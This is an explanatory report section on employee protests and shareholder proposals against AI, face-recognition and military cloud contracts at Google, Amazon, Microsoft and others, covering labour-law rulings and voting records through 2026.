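IBM's exit from facial recognition was narrower than a reader of its 2020 letter could reasonably have expected. In 2023 the company won a £54.7 million British government contract for a biometrics system that would include face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM denied that the contract conflicted with its promise, saying it had renounced general-purpose products and mass surveillance.

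American police had many other suppliers, including NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs copied from the internet. Clearview said in early 2020, before the pauses, that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its product within a year. By 2023 its chief executive claimed that it had run nearly a million searches for US police. In 2025 ICE signed a $3.75 million contract with the company.

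These specialists only partly replaced Amazon and Microsoft, since police were already buying from them and the two larger companies had few police customers. But the pauses did little to reduce police use of face recognition overall, and they left the market to firms less vulnerable to consumer pressure. A police chief might welcome that, since investigators kept a tool that can identify a suspect from a blurry video. A civil rights campaigner could reply that Amazon would have made the technology cheaper and more common had it kept selling to police, which is plausible but hard to test.

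### What researchers concluded

Belfield, writing just before the pauses, tried to explain why AI activism had worked so far by applying two theories to selected cases from 2013 to 2019. One was the theory of bargaining power described earlier. The other concerned "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share beliefs about their field and want similar policies. Such groups are more persuasive when an issue is new and uncertain, when they can reach decision-makers, and when they are more united than their opponents.

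Belfield concluded that success had depended on a shared culture and scarce talent, and warned that the experts' influence could shrink as the issues became more familiar and political. The immigration campaigns fit that warning, because engineers have special authority on whether face recognition makes mistakes but hardly any on whom a country should deport.

The study's main weakness is its choice of cases. Belfield presented them as illustrations and gave most space to successes. Only a short passage covers ICE and the border agency, where organising was not so "clearly successful". Talent was also scarce at Microsoft and Salesforce, so scarcity alone cannot explain why Google gave way over Maven when those two companies did not. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) still relies on Belfield's two explanations to argue that AI workers can influence international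 politics.

*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) provides a broader record. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan collected protests by tech workers from English-language news and from organisers, reporters and the public. An action counted if at least two current or recent employees took part and tried to bring a shared cause to people outside their group. The archive contains more than 300 actions from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 25 involved AI, and ten of those opposed specific corporate contracts.

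Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found that workers justified their demands in three ways: the technology harmed them, they had built it and wanted a say in its use, or they understood its dangers better than managers did. The HoloLens letter is an example of the second. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan argue that a company's internal ethics process cannot settle such disputes fairly because the company has its own interests. They recommend outside arbitrators.

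The archive is better for studying what workers demand than how often they win. It does not score outcomes, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate. It also omits protests that never reached the press, and seven American companies account for 58% of the actions it records. The selection of actions for its AI list is odd. The list includes the Microsoft petition about ICE, although Nadella said the contract covered email and documents, but omits the Amazon staff letter about Rekognition.

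The number of signatures can be a misleading measure of employees' leverage. In June 2018, nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. They were far fewer than the 650 who signed at Salesforce, but they were withholding work that Google needed.

Individual refusal also has limits. Liz O'Sullivan worked at Clarifai, a small company that was also a Maven contractor, and asked its chief executive in January 2019 whether its technology would end up in weapons. The chief executive later said that Clarifai would probably provide technology for autonomous weapons, and O'Sullivan resigned the next day. She told Maldonado that tech workers have a lot of power, "but tech executives have more", and that legislation would achieve more than protest or resignation.

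## 2019 to 2024: dismissals, Project Nimbus and the limits of labour law

In November 2019 Google fired Rebecca Rivers, Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman, three engineers who had drafted a petition that summer against working for immigration agencies. Nearly 1,500 colleagues eventually signed it, according to a *Vox* article that Bruce Hahne excerpted. Google also fired Laurence Berland, an engineer who had been looking into its use of an anti-union consulting firm. Over the next five years Google and Amazon dismissed dozens more employees who had protested. None of them has won a ruling on whether US labour law protects staff who object to a customer.

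### The Google organisers

Google said it fired the four engineers over data security. It accused them of "clear and repeated violations" of its policies, including opening documents outside the scope of their jobs (Bergen and Eidelson, 2019, *Google Employees Fired Amid Activism Plan Federal Labor Complaint*). A spokeswoman said Google had dismissed nobody for raising concerns, but the engineers said it had fired them for organising against the border agency contract and for other workplace advocacy. Rivers and Berland were already on leave by then, and more than 200 people had rallied outside Google's San Francisco office to demand their return, according to Fortune (2019).

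Part of the dispute concerned Berland's use of colleagues' calendars. He had signed up for alerts when certain calendars changed, hoping to learn about the consultants' role in what he saw as censorship of internal criticism (Eidelson, 2021, *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism*). Berland said any employee could open the calendars. Google said he had abused privileged access and caused colleagues a lot of stress. Both accounts could be true, since a calendar can be open to every employee and still not be meant for monitoring colleagues.

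Google fired a fifth employee, Kathryn Spiers, after she wrote a browser pop-up that told colleagues about their labour rights. The five took their cases to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labour rights in private companies. Its general counsel decides which complaints to prosecute, and a board of up to five members rules on them. The president nominates both the general counsel and the board members.

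*Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges* (Abril, 2020) reports that in December 2020 the agency accused Google of spying on workers and illegally firing Berland and Spiers. But the agency rejected the claims of Rivers, Duke and Waldman, because its lawyers thought labour law did not cover opposition to a contract. Joe Biden became president the next month and replaced the general counsel. In May 2021 the acting general counsel, Peter Ohr, reversed the decision on the three petition authors, although the facts of their dismissals had not changed. Ohr believed that labour law could cover political advocacy if it had a "direct nexus" to people's interests as employees.

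At the trial that August, Google's lawyer denied that the petition was the reason for the dismissals, but argued that firing people "for protesting their choice of customers" would have been lawful anyway, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Google says its employees have no legal right to protest contract decisions*. The judge never ruled on that argument. Berland had already settled privately, and the hearings stopped in a dispute over whether Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, had to testify. In March 2022 the six remaining workers settled on undisclosed terms, Dave and Love reported for Reuters. Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, said they were emotionally exhausted, although settling meant giving up the chance to reveal more about Project Vivian, Google's effort to counter worker activism. Spiers concluded that "there is no real recourse", according to OnLabor's *Today’s News & Commentary*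 (2022).

### Amazon, and Google's AI ethics team

Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two tech workers whom Amazon fired in April 2020, had an easier case. They had criticised the company's treatment of warehouse staff during the pandemic and its effect on the climate. Amazon said they had repeatedly broken internal policies. They replied that Amazon enforced those policies selectively, including one that barred employees from discussing its business without a manager's approval, according to NECN.

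The NLRB found in April 2021 that the dismissals were illegal, and Amazon settled that September, before a trial. Cunningham and Costa said Amazon would pay their lost wages and post a notice telling its tech and warehouse workers that it cannot fire people for organising (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Reaches Private Settlement With Workers Who Criticized Warehouse Conditions*, 2021). Warehouse safety is plainly a working condition, so the agency needed no new theory to defend Cunningham and Costa. If they had campaigned only on the climate, they would probably have had as much trouble as the Google petitioners.

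Timnit Gebru, who had co-written the 2018 study of errors in face-analysis software, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In late 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper, and said she would agree a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions. She also emailed an internal group to criticise Google's record on diversity. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation with immediate effect, and cited the email as conduct unfit for a manager. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her.

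More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and Sundar Pichai apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at the company. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell as well, saying she had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. She had reportedly used a script to search her own messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru.

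Neither departure led to a public legal ruling. US labour law excludes supervisors, so it probably would not have protected either person. Google promised new procedures for sensitive departures, but it had removed two people whose job was to find problems with its AI before they reached customers.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply Israel's government with cloud computing and AI. *‘These mass, illegal firings will not stop us’* (Berger, 2024) reports Google's statement that the work is "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence. But Time found that Google had a contract with Israel's defence ministry. Pichai defended the project as a partnership with a government that shares democratic values, much as Satya Nadella had defended Microsoft's army contract. Israel's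 supporters would add that a country Hamas attacked in October 2023 needs suppliers it can depend on.

In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published an investigation based on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. According to the investigation, republished by The Wire as *No restrictions and a secret wink*, Google and Amazon agreed not to restrict how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. The Jerusalem Post adds that they cannot suspend or revoke Israel's access on those grounds. The companies also reportedly agreed to signal to Israel when a foreign court makes them hand over Israeli data, and to pay Israel 100,000 shekels within 24 hours if they cannot legally reveal which country is involved.

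Google disputes this account. It said that a request for proposals is not a final contract, that its usual policies govern Nimbus, and that the idea of it evading legal obligations was "categorically wrong" (Engadget, *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*, 2025). The first point does not settle the matter, because the reporters say they also had the finalised contract. The full text is not public.

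If the reporting is right, these terms weaken any later protest because the supplier can only carry on or break the contract. Under an ordinary contract, a company can respond to its staff by banning one use or cutting off part of the service, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military unit in 2025. Executives also can no longer reassure staff that the company would cut off abusive customers, as Andy Jassy did at Amazon over Rekognition. Under the reported terms, Amazon could not cut off Israel for breaking its policies.

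Breaking the contract would also be expensive. In the earlier example of a small contract, the executive gained 30 million dollars by keeping it and 55 million by dropping it. If keeping it also avoided 40 million in damages, it would be worth 70 million to keep, and the protest would fail despite being as costly as before. Employees therefore have the most leverage before the company signs, which is usually before they know the terms.

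According to the investigation, Israel expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in Gaza and the West Bank. Any government that had seen Google leave Project Maven would have had another reason to want such terms.

### The April 2024 sit-ins

On 16 April 2024 members of No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign to end Nimbus, protested at Google offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest* (Alba and Love, 2024) reports that the protesters in New York and Sunnyvale sat in for nearly ten hours, until police arrested nine of them for trespassing. In Sunnyvale they used the empty office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, and told him to drop the project on a banner they taped inside its window, according to Legal Newsline.

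Google fired 28 employees the next evening. It said they had physically impeded colleagues' work and that protesters had refused several requests to leave. One participant said the protesters had obstructed nobody and left as soon as anyone asked. That account is hard to reconcile with nine arrests for trespassing. Google fired more employees the next Monday. Khatami, Montes and Sim (2024), in *Google Fired Us for Protesting Its Complicity in the War on Gaza*, put the total at 50, counting 30 in the first round and 20 in the second. They relied on workers' own reports because Google had not given them a full count.

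Some of the workers Google fired said they had only watched the protest. The Washington Post's *Fired Google Workers Who Protested Israel Deal File Complaint With Labor Board* (2024) describes a software engineer who stopped by for 25 minutes around noon and another five that afternoon. He learned by email the following night that he had been fired, without a meeting or any questions about what he had done. Google said that all of the first 28 workers it fired had taken part in disruptive activity and that it had video to prove it. Pichai told staff that work was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

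On 29 April 2024 the dismissed workers filed a charge with the NLRB, arguing that the protest was directly connected to their working conditions. Some of their demands did bear directly on those conditions. Besides cancelling Nimbus, they wanted Google to stop the harassment and censorship of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff, address the project's effects on employees' health, and end retaliation against people who spoke out. In May 2026 the NLRB's docket for *Google, LLC* (2024) still listed the case as open, with no ruling.

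Some of the workers have made more progress under civil rights law, which forbids employers to punish people for opposing discrimination at work. A group of them sued in April 2025, and Google argued that their protest was too disruptive for the law to protect. That September a federal judge let the main claims proceed because she needed more facts, according to HR Dive. In July 2026 a judge in New York allowed part of a similar suit to proceed, brought by an employee named Skaf who had complained to Google about anti-Arab harassment a month before the sit-in (Reason, *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests*, 2026). These suits could produce punitive damages, which the NLRB cannot award, but they concern discrimination among colleagues and will not decide whether employees may protest against a customer.

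### What labour law protects

Under Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, employees may engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. Section 8(a)(1) makes it illegal for an employer to interfere with that right (Foley's *NLRB Advice Memo Concludes Noncompete Agreements Do Not Violate the National Labor* (2026) quotes both). For a dismissed protester to win, the answer to each of these questions generally has to be yes:

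1. **Coverage:** Does the Act cover this worker? It leaves out supervisors, among others.
2. **Joint action:** Did the worker act with colleagues, or on their behalf?
3. **Aim:** Was at least one purpose to improve their situation as employees?
4. **Means:** Did they protest in a way the law tolerates?
5. **Cause:** Did the employer fire them because of the protest, when it would not have fired them anyway for a lawful reason?

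Employees who object to a customer usually lack legal protection because their aim is too far removed from their own interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that employees may pursue those interests beyond their own workplace, but held that at some point the link becomes too "attenuated". The NLRB applied this test generously in 2024, when it sided with a Home Depot worker who had refused to remove a Black Lives Matter message from an apron. It protected the worker because the message grew out of complaints about racism in that store. Working conditions only had to be one objective, even if others mattered more.

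In July 2026 NLRB lawyers advised on the case of two employees whom Microsoft had fired over a demonstration about Gaza. They concluded in *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026) that the protesters wanted to end Microsoft's ties with its customer Israel, raise awareness and collect money for relief. The invitation linked indirectly to an old petition that included one demand about employees' safety, but the lawyers did not think this was enough to make working conditions an objective of the protest.

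The employees had also argued that doing business with Israel could damage Microsoft's reputation, then its profits and eventually their pay. The lawyers rejected this too, citing earlier decisions holding that employees' attempts to influence a company's general direction or its product fall outside the Act. This seems legally right, because almost every business decision affects profits, so the employees' argument would extend the Act to almost any disagreement with management.

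The labour scholar John Logan offers a better argument for the protesters, telling Alba and Love that a say in how others use their work is arguably a key issue for tech workers. This is most convincing for engineers assigned to the project. A demand for the right to refuse the assignment would concern their own jobs and would probably fit the Act much better than a demand to cancel the contract. Some Google employees asked to move to other projects, but the campaign's first demand was cancellation.

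Google's protesters have a stronger case than Microsoft's that labour law protects their aims, because their demands covered harassment and health. But an appeals court has warned that employees cannot win protection by "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one".

Employees who occupy an office can also lose legal protection because of how they protest. In 1939 the Supreme Court held that a company could fire strikers who had seized its factory, even though the company had broken labour law. For peaceful stoppages on an employer's property, the NLRB has weighed factors such as how long people stayed, whether they kept others from working and whether managers had warned them to leave. In 2005 it ruled against workers who had protested about pay and conditions for about 12 hours in their employer's car park. Google employees who stayed in Kurian's office for most of a day after warnings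 would probably lose even if they had been asking for a pay rise. An employee who watched for half an hour has a much stronger case that their conduct was acceptable, but still has to show that the protest was about working conditions.

The Microsoft memo is not binding (Decker, 2026, *September 4, 2026*), but it matters because workers cannot take these claims to court themselves. If the general counsel declines to prosecute, the case is normally over. A future general counsel could take another view, as Ohr did in 2021. The lawyer Hugh Murray says in McCarter's *New NLRB memo shows limited labor protections for political protest* that a board under a different administration might too.

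### A weaker labour board

President Trump dismissed a member of the NLRB in January 2025, so for nearly all of that year the board lacked the three members it needs to decide cases. Its staff could still investigate and its judges could hold trials, but if an employer lost and appealed, the board could not decide the appeal. The board had enough members again by April 2026, when it ruled against Google in a separate case.

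That has not helped political protesters much. In August 2026 the board decided that Whole Foods could lawfully ban Black Lives Matter clothing during working time, because nobody had shown that the workers wore it to improve their conditions (Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Holds Whole Foods Lawfully Prohibited Employees from Wearing 'Black Lives Matter'* (2026)). The next month it scrapped tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. The general counsel, Crystal Carey, also wants the board to overturn the Home Depot decision. A ruling might now leave the Google workers, who have waited for one since 2024, worse off than if the board never ruled.

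SpaceX employees lost access to the National Labor Relations Board in February 2026, when it gave up oversight of Elon Musk's rocket company. They now fall under a different labour law without equivalent protection for collective action (Insurance Journal's *Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* (2026)).

Even workers who win their cases get little. The NLRB can order a company to reinstate a worker and pay lost wages, minus what the worker earned elsewhere in the meantime. It cannot impose punitive damages or hold executives personally liable, and appeals can take years. An engineer on $300,000 a year who took four months to find an equally paid job would be owed $100,000, and 50 such engineers would be owed $5 million. A company with a share in a $1.2 billion contract could treat that as a minor expense.

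### The case for discipline

Employers have good reasons to punish some protesters. A company that holds other people's data cannot let staff decide when a cause justifies looking through internal files. People who occupy an office stop others from using it, and a company that allows this for one cause will find it hard to refuse the opposing one. Google's internal forums carried both pro-Palestinian and pro-Israeli posts after the sit-ins, and some employees thought the subject did not belong at work. Redmond (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, stresses that employees have no blanket protection for protests about social causes unrelated to the workplace. Google also described the campaign as mostly the work of outsiders, joined by a small number of its employees. If so, the protesters had a weak claim to choose the company's customers.

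These arguments are strongest against the people who refused to leave Kurian's office, and much weaker against someone who watched briefly and lost their job a day later without an interview. The arguments also depend on Google applying its rules evenly, which Skaf disputes. According to her lawsuit, moderators removed her post reading "Palestine will prevail" but left up one reading "Israel will prevail", apparently because it predated a new rule.

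### Whether dismissals reduced protest

Protest at Google continued after the 2019 dismissals. Employees campaigned against police contracts in June 2020, and hundreds formed a union in January 2021. Duke said one colleague's first text after the firings was "We need a union now". The 2024 sit-ins were more disruptive than any petition, and one of the dismissed workers claimed support for the campaign grew afterwards. But organisers have an obvious reason to say so, and there is no record of employees who keep quiet out of fear.

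The effect of the dismissals is hard to isolate because Google was also making protest harder in other ways. By late 2019 it had ended its freewheeling weekly staff meetings, restricted access to internal documents and discouraged political discussion.

In July 2026 Google workers delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures asking for protection from layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). About as many had opposed Maven, when Google's workforce was roughly half the size. Unlike the Maven protest, the petition made the kind of demand that labour law covers. Fear of dismissal may have pushed some employees towards safer subjects, but a wave of layoffs across the industry is enough to explain why they chose this one.

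The clearer change is that Google's executives became less afraid of losing employees. In 2018 about a dozen resignations helped push the company out of Maven. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees in a week and kept Nimbus, the contract they were protesting against. In April 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in *Google and Amazon* that both companies had still refused to act on the risks of Nimbus.

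## 2019 to 2025: how shareholders voted on AI and what followed

In 2019 some Amazon shareholders took the dispute over sales of Rekognition, the company's face recognition software, to the annual meeting. By 2025 investors had voted on dozens of requests about AI. None won a majority at Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Apple or Netflix. The clearest gains were promises of disclosure from three companies not usually thought of as AI suppliers.

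### Amazon tries to keep Rekognition off the ballot

One 2019 proposal asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to governments unless its board concluded that the sales did not violate civil liberties. Another asked for an independent study of the threat to privacy and civil rights. The sponsors, who included a religious order, worked with Open MIC, a group that campaigns through technology companies' investors. *Risks of Sales of Facial Recognition Software* (2019) drew on the staff campaign, citing the 450 employees who had made the same demand and describing their discontent as a risk to retaining staff.

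Amazon asked SEC staff for permission to leave both proposals out. According to Compliance Week, it argued that they dealt with ordinary business, that face recognition was not a significant part of its business, and that the second proposal largely repeated the first. The staff refused on 28 March. Amazon took the unusual step of asking them to reconsider, and they refused again on 3 April (Dastin and Kerber 2019, Reuters).

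A proposal's wording affected whether Amazon could leave it out. The proposal about one controversial product went forward, but also on 28 March, the SEC (2019) let Amazon leave out a broader one for a board committee on the social consequences of all its products, because it did not appear to focus on an issue that went beyond ordinary business.

At the May meeting, shareholders voted on two proposals about the same product. The proposal for a study won 28.2% of the vote, about 11 times the 2.5% for a halt to government sales, based on vote counts published by the technology site GeekWire. Those percentages exclude abstentions, which Amazon counts as votes against, lowering the results to 27.5% and 2.4%. Jeff Bezos controlled about 16% of the shares, too few to have decided either result.

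### The request that came back every year

Investors refiled the proposal for a Rekognition study every year until 2024. From 2020, the American Baptist Home Mission Society also made a broader request. The version in Amazon's *Shareholder Proposal Requesting a Report on Customer Due Diligence* (2022) requested an independent report on whether customers' use of the company's surveillance, computer vision and cloud products contributes to human rights violations.

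SOC Investment Group (2020), a shareholder campaign group, calculated that both requests won about 32% of the vote in May 2020, or about 40% excluding insiders' shares. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2021), the filing in which a company reports its votes, shows that support rose to about 35%, and its *Form 8-K* (2022) shows that it passed 40%. Support slipped a little in 2023. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2024) shows that it then fell to 19.1% for the Rekognition study and 16.8% for the report on customers.

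Neither request was on the ballot in 2025, probably because both had fallen below the 25% threshold for repeated proposals. If so, the 2024 result temporarily ended the campaign's access to the ballot.

Amazon paused police use of Rekognition about two weeks after the 2020 vote. George Floyd's murder, in the same week as the shareholder meeting, is a far better explanation for the pause than the vote. Support was 32%, not much more than the 28% a year earlier, after which Amazon took no action.

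### The voting record

All percentages in the table exclude abstentions. Most are calculated from vote counts in company filings, including the *Form 8-K* filings of Alphabet (2024 and 2025), Meta (2024) and Amazon (2025). The Apple and Netflix figures come from Cave, O'Brien and Hearon (2024), *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals*, a review by the consultancy FTI. Meta's 2025 figure comes from *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an entry in the database of PRI, a UN-backed investor network. For other companies, both sources match the filings when abstentions are excluded. "None known" means that no public record connects a later change to the vote. The table omits Microsoft because its 2025 votes were tied to its work for the Israeli military.

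| Company and year | Request | Support | What the company did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon 2019 | Halt face recognition sales to governments unless the board clears them | 2.5% | Kept selling to police until June 2020 |
| Amazon 2019 | Independent study of Rekognition | 28.2% | No study; investors refiled |
| Amazon 2020 | Rekognition study; report on customers' use | 32.1%; 32.0% | Paused police use for a year, two weeks later |
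| Amazon 2021 | Same two requests | 34.3%; 35.3% | Had made the pause indefinite that month |
| Amazon 2022 | Same two requests | 40.7%; 40.3% | Granted neither; investors refiled |
| Alphabet 2022 | Report reassessing military and police work | 9.2% | Kept Project Nimbus, which the proposal criticised |
| Amazon 2024 | Rekognition study; report on customers' use | 19.1%; 16.8% | Neither request on the 2025 ballot |
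| Amazon 2024 | Board committee on AI and human rights | 9.7% | No committee; milder request in 2025 |
| Apple 2024 | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | 37.5% | None known |
| Netflix 2024 | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | 43.3% | None known |
| Alphabet 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 17.6% | None known |
| Alphabet 2024 | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 18.6% | No assessment; investors refiled |
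| Alphabet 2024 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 7.4% | New risk committee in October 2025; no known link |
| Meta 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 16.7% | None known |
| Meta 2024 | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 14.5% | None known |
| Amazon 2025 | Assessment of the board's oversight of AI | 10.3% | None known |
| Amazon 2025 | Report on use of outside data in AI | 10.8% | None known |
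| Amazon 2025 | Report on data centres and climate goals | 20.1% | Not granted; investors refiled in 2026 |
| Alphabet 2025 | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 14.3% | None known |
| Alphabet 2025 | Report on use of outside data in AI | 12.4% | Not granted; investors refiled in 2026 |
| Alphabet 2025 | Report on human rights checks in conflict areas | 4.5% | None known |
| Alphabet 2025 | Report on discrimination by generative AI | 0.5% | None known |
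| Meta 2025 | Report on use of outside data in AI | 9.9% | Not granted; investors refiled in 2026 |

The Alphabet and Meta results understate outside investors' support because founders control most of the votes at both companies. Non-insider support for the misinformation report was 53.6% at Meta (Open MIC, *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*) and 45.7% at Alphabet (Open MIC, *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet*, 2024).

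The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, filed the proposals at Apple and Netflix. Neither company has a controlling founder, and both requests were modest. The writers' and actors' strikes of 2023 had also made AI an urgent subject in entertainment. A similar request by the New York City pension funds at Paramount won 2.4% of the vote, but one shareholder held 77% of the shares.

### Why support fell

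*A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, one of the two largest proxy advisers, reports that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The 2024 average is hard to reconcile with the companies' filings. The eight AI proposals in the table for that year (counting Amazon's two repeated requests separately) received 7.4% to 19.1% support and averaged 15.0%, so Glass Lewis must have counted other proposals or used another method. Based on the filings, support appears to have fallen by a third in 2025, rather than by more than half as in Glass Lewis' figures.

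Some of that drop came from a change in what investors asked for. Alphabet's three AI proposals in 2025 came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group; Inspire Investing, a Christian fund manager; and SHARE, a Canadian group that represents institutional investors (Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025)). The proposal about discrimination by generative AI won almost no support. The other two averaged 13.3%, close to the 14.5% average for Alphabet's three AI proposals in 2024.

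The request for an assessment of AI-driven advertising was the same in both years, and support for it fell from 18.6% to 14.3%. The two repeated requests at Amazon had already lost more than half their support between 2022 and 2024. Five other requests were on Amazon's ballot in both 2022 and 2024, so they can be used for comparison.

| Request at Amazon | 2022 | 2024 | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
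| Customers' use of its technology | 40.3% | 16.8% | −58% |
| Rekognition study | 40.7% | 19.1% | −53% |
| Plastic packaging | 48.9% | 28.6% | −41% |
| Lobbying | 47.3% | 29.7% | −37% |
| Warehouse conditions | 44.0% | 31.2% | −29% |
| Freedom of association | 38.9% | 31.8% | −18% |
| Pay gaps by sex and race | 28.8% | 29.4% | +2% |

Investor support for social and environmental proposals was falling in general, but it fell the most for these two. The pause on police use may have persuaded some investors that Amazon had dealt with the worst risk, though that would explain the Rekognition vote better than the one on customers generally.

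Open MIC's *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023) raised the suspicion that companies were urging friendly investors to abstain. Abstentions rose, but only to about 2% of the 2024 votes on customers' use. Even if every abstainer had voted in favour, support would have been under 19%.

A retreat by the largest fund managers is a more plausible explanation. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have all pulled back from such proposals, according to Insurance Journal (2026). They hold large stakes in most big American companies, so a few decisions can change a result substantially. If holders of 20% of the votes switch from yes to no, support falls by 20 points even if everyone else votes as before. The totals at Amazon are consistent with such a switch, but they don't show which shareholders switched.

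Between 2024 and 2025, average support across the US market fell from 15% to 12% for social proposals and from 18% to 13% for environmental ones, while support for governance proposals held steady at about 35% (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Proxy Season Highlights*, 2025). *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra, 2025), written for the proxy adviser ISS, found that support for AI proposals also fell, but less steeply than the general decline, except for environmental AI proposals.

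ISS backed 39% of sustainability proposals in 2024 and 7% in 2025, while Glass Lewis's support fell from 26% to 21%, according to research by SquareWell Partners reported in IPE (2026). Glass Lewis still recommended voting for the Alphabet proposals on data and advertising in 2025, so the loss of ISS's support could explain some of the fall in shareholder support that year.

Republican politicians had attacked fund managers for weighing social and environmental concerns, and some state legislatures were considering bills against the practice. A manager that votes for fewer such proposals may be responding to that pressure or may think the proposals have got worse, and its votes would look the same either way. The big drop in support at Amazon had happened by May 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office and before the SEC issued stricter guidance in February 2025, so neither can have caused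 it.

### Proposals withdrawn after an agreement

Vote results don't show when a company makes concessions before the vote. Cave and colleagues found 23 AI proposals at US companies between January 2023 and June 2024, and sponsors withdrew three of them. The AFL-CIO withdrew its proposals at Comcast and Disney after both companies promised to disclose more about their use of AI. Disney had first tried to exclude the proposal from its ballot, as Apple had, but SEC staff rejected both companies' requests.

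The third case is easier to check. In March 2024, SHARE withdrew a proposal at UnitedHealth Group, a health insurer, after the company promised to report on its ethical guidelines, governance and complaints procedures for AI. In May, UnitedHealth published a sustainability report with a section on those subjects, including an independent assessment of its AI programme.

Shareholders withdrew three of the 23 proposals, or 13%, far below the record 49% of environmental and social proposals withdrawn in 2021. The count may omit private settlements. None of the three known agreements involved a company that sells AI to armies or police. Open MIC complained that neither Amazon nor Alphabet had contacted it in 2023 about any of the proposals it supported. Amazon does settle on other subjects. In 2019, for example, it resolved some investors' concerns about climate before the meeting.

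A request that Amazon conduct a racial equity audit failed in 2021 with 44% of the vote, but the next year the company agreed to audit its hourly workforce, as Bloomberg (2022) reported. The requests about customers won nearly as much support in 2022 and got no comparable response. Amazon may have found the workforce audit easier to grant because it did not involve examining a customer.

### What finance research finds

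Outsiders usually can't see private talks between shareholders and companies, but for *Active Ownership* (2015), Dimson, Karakaş and Li obtained one large asset manager's records of 2,152 attempts to influence 613 American companies on environmental, social and governance matters between 1999 and 2009. About 18% succeeded. Success was more likely where a company cared about its reputation and could easily make the change. Over the following year, shares in companies where an attempt succeeded returned about 7 percentage points more than those of similar-sized companies, while failed attempts had no such effect. However, the manager chose its own targets and may have picked companies that were ready to change.

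Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe came closer to establishing cause and effect in *The Vote Is Cast* (2012). From almost 4,000 governance proposals made between 1997 and 2007, they compared those that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. A company where a proposal wins 51% should be much like one where it wins 49%, so any later difference between them probably comes from the vote. They estimated that adopting a governance proposal raised a company's value by 2.8%. This method only measures effects for votes near 50%, so it can't show the effect of a request that wins 17%.

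*Shareholder Activism and CEO Pay* (Ertimur, Ferri and Muslu, 2011) found that activism had little effect on pay practices overall, but that companies with unusually high pay cut it when investors campaigned against directors' re-election. *Shareholder Activism and Firms' Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risks* (Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan, 2021) found that environmental proposals led large American companies to disclose more about their climate risks, especially when long-term institutional investors had filed the proposals.

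The climate finding probably applies best to AI. Investors asked for information and got it, as they did at UnitedHealth. The results on pay and governance are less useful for a contested contract. Cutting the chief executive's pay saves money and changing a voting rule loses no revenue, but dropping a government customer can be expensive. An advisory vote gives a board little reason to accept that loss unless investors are also ready to remove directors.

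### From a report to a changed contract

If Amazon had agreed to the 2022 shareholder request about its customers, an independent assessor would have examined its checks on them and published the findings, but every contract would have stayed in force. The report might later have given staff and journalists evidence that they otherwise have to get from leaks.

Apart from the 2019 proposal for a halt, the Alphabet proposal described in PRI's *Report on Policies Regarding Military and Militarized Policing Agencies* came closest to a demand about deployment. It cited Maven, the border agency petition and Nimbus, but asked only for a report that would consider, among other changes, a policy of avoiding contracts with military and militarized policing agencies. It won 9.2% of the vote.

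Sponsors therefore have to leave the decision with management if they want large funds' votes, because requests that would take it away attract hardly any support. Boards have a reasonable defence of this outcome. In opposing the 2024 proposals, they said that they already had suitable policies and that more disclosure could reveal strategy. Amazon's board can add that most outside shareholders agreed with it, since even in 2020 about 60% of non-insider votes went against both requests. An investor who thinks face recognition helps the police, or that Amazon's executives know its customers better than a fund manager does, had good reason to vote no.

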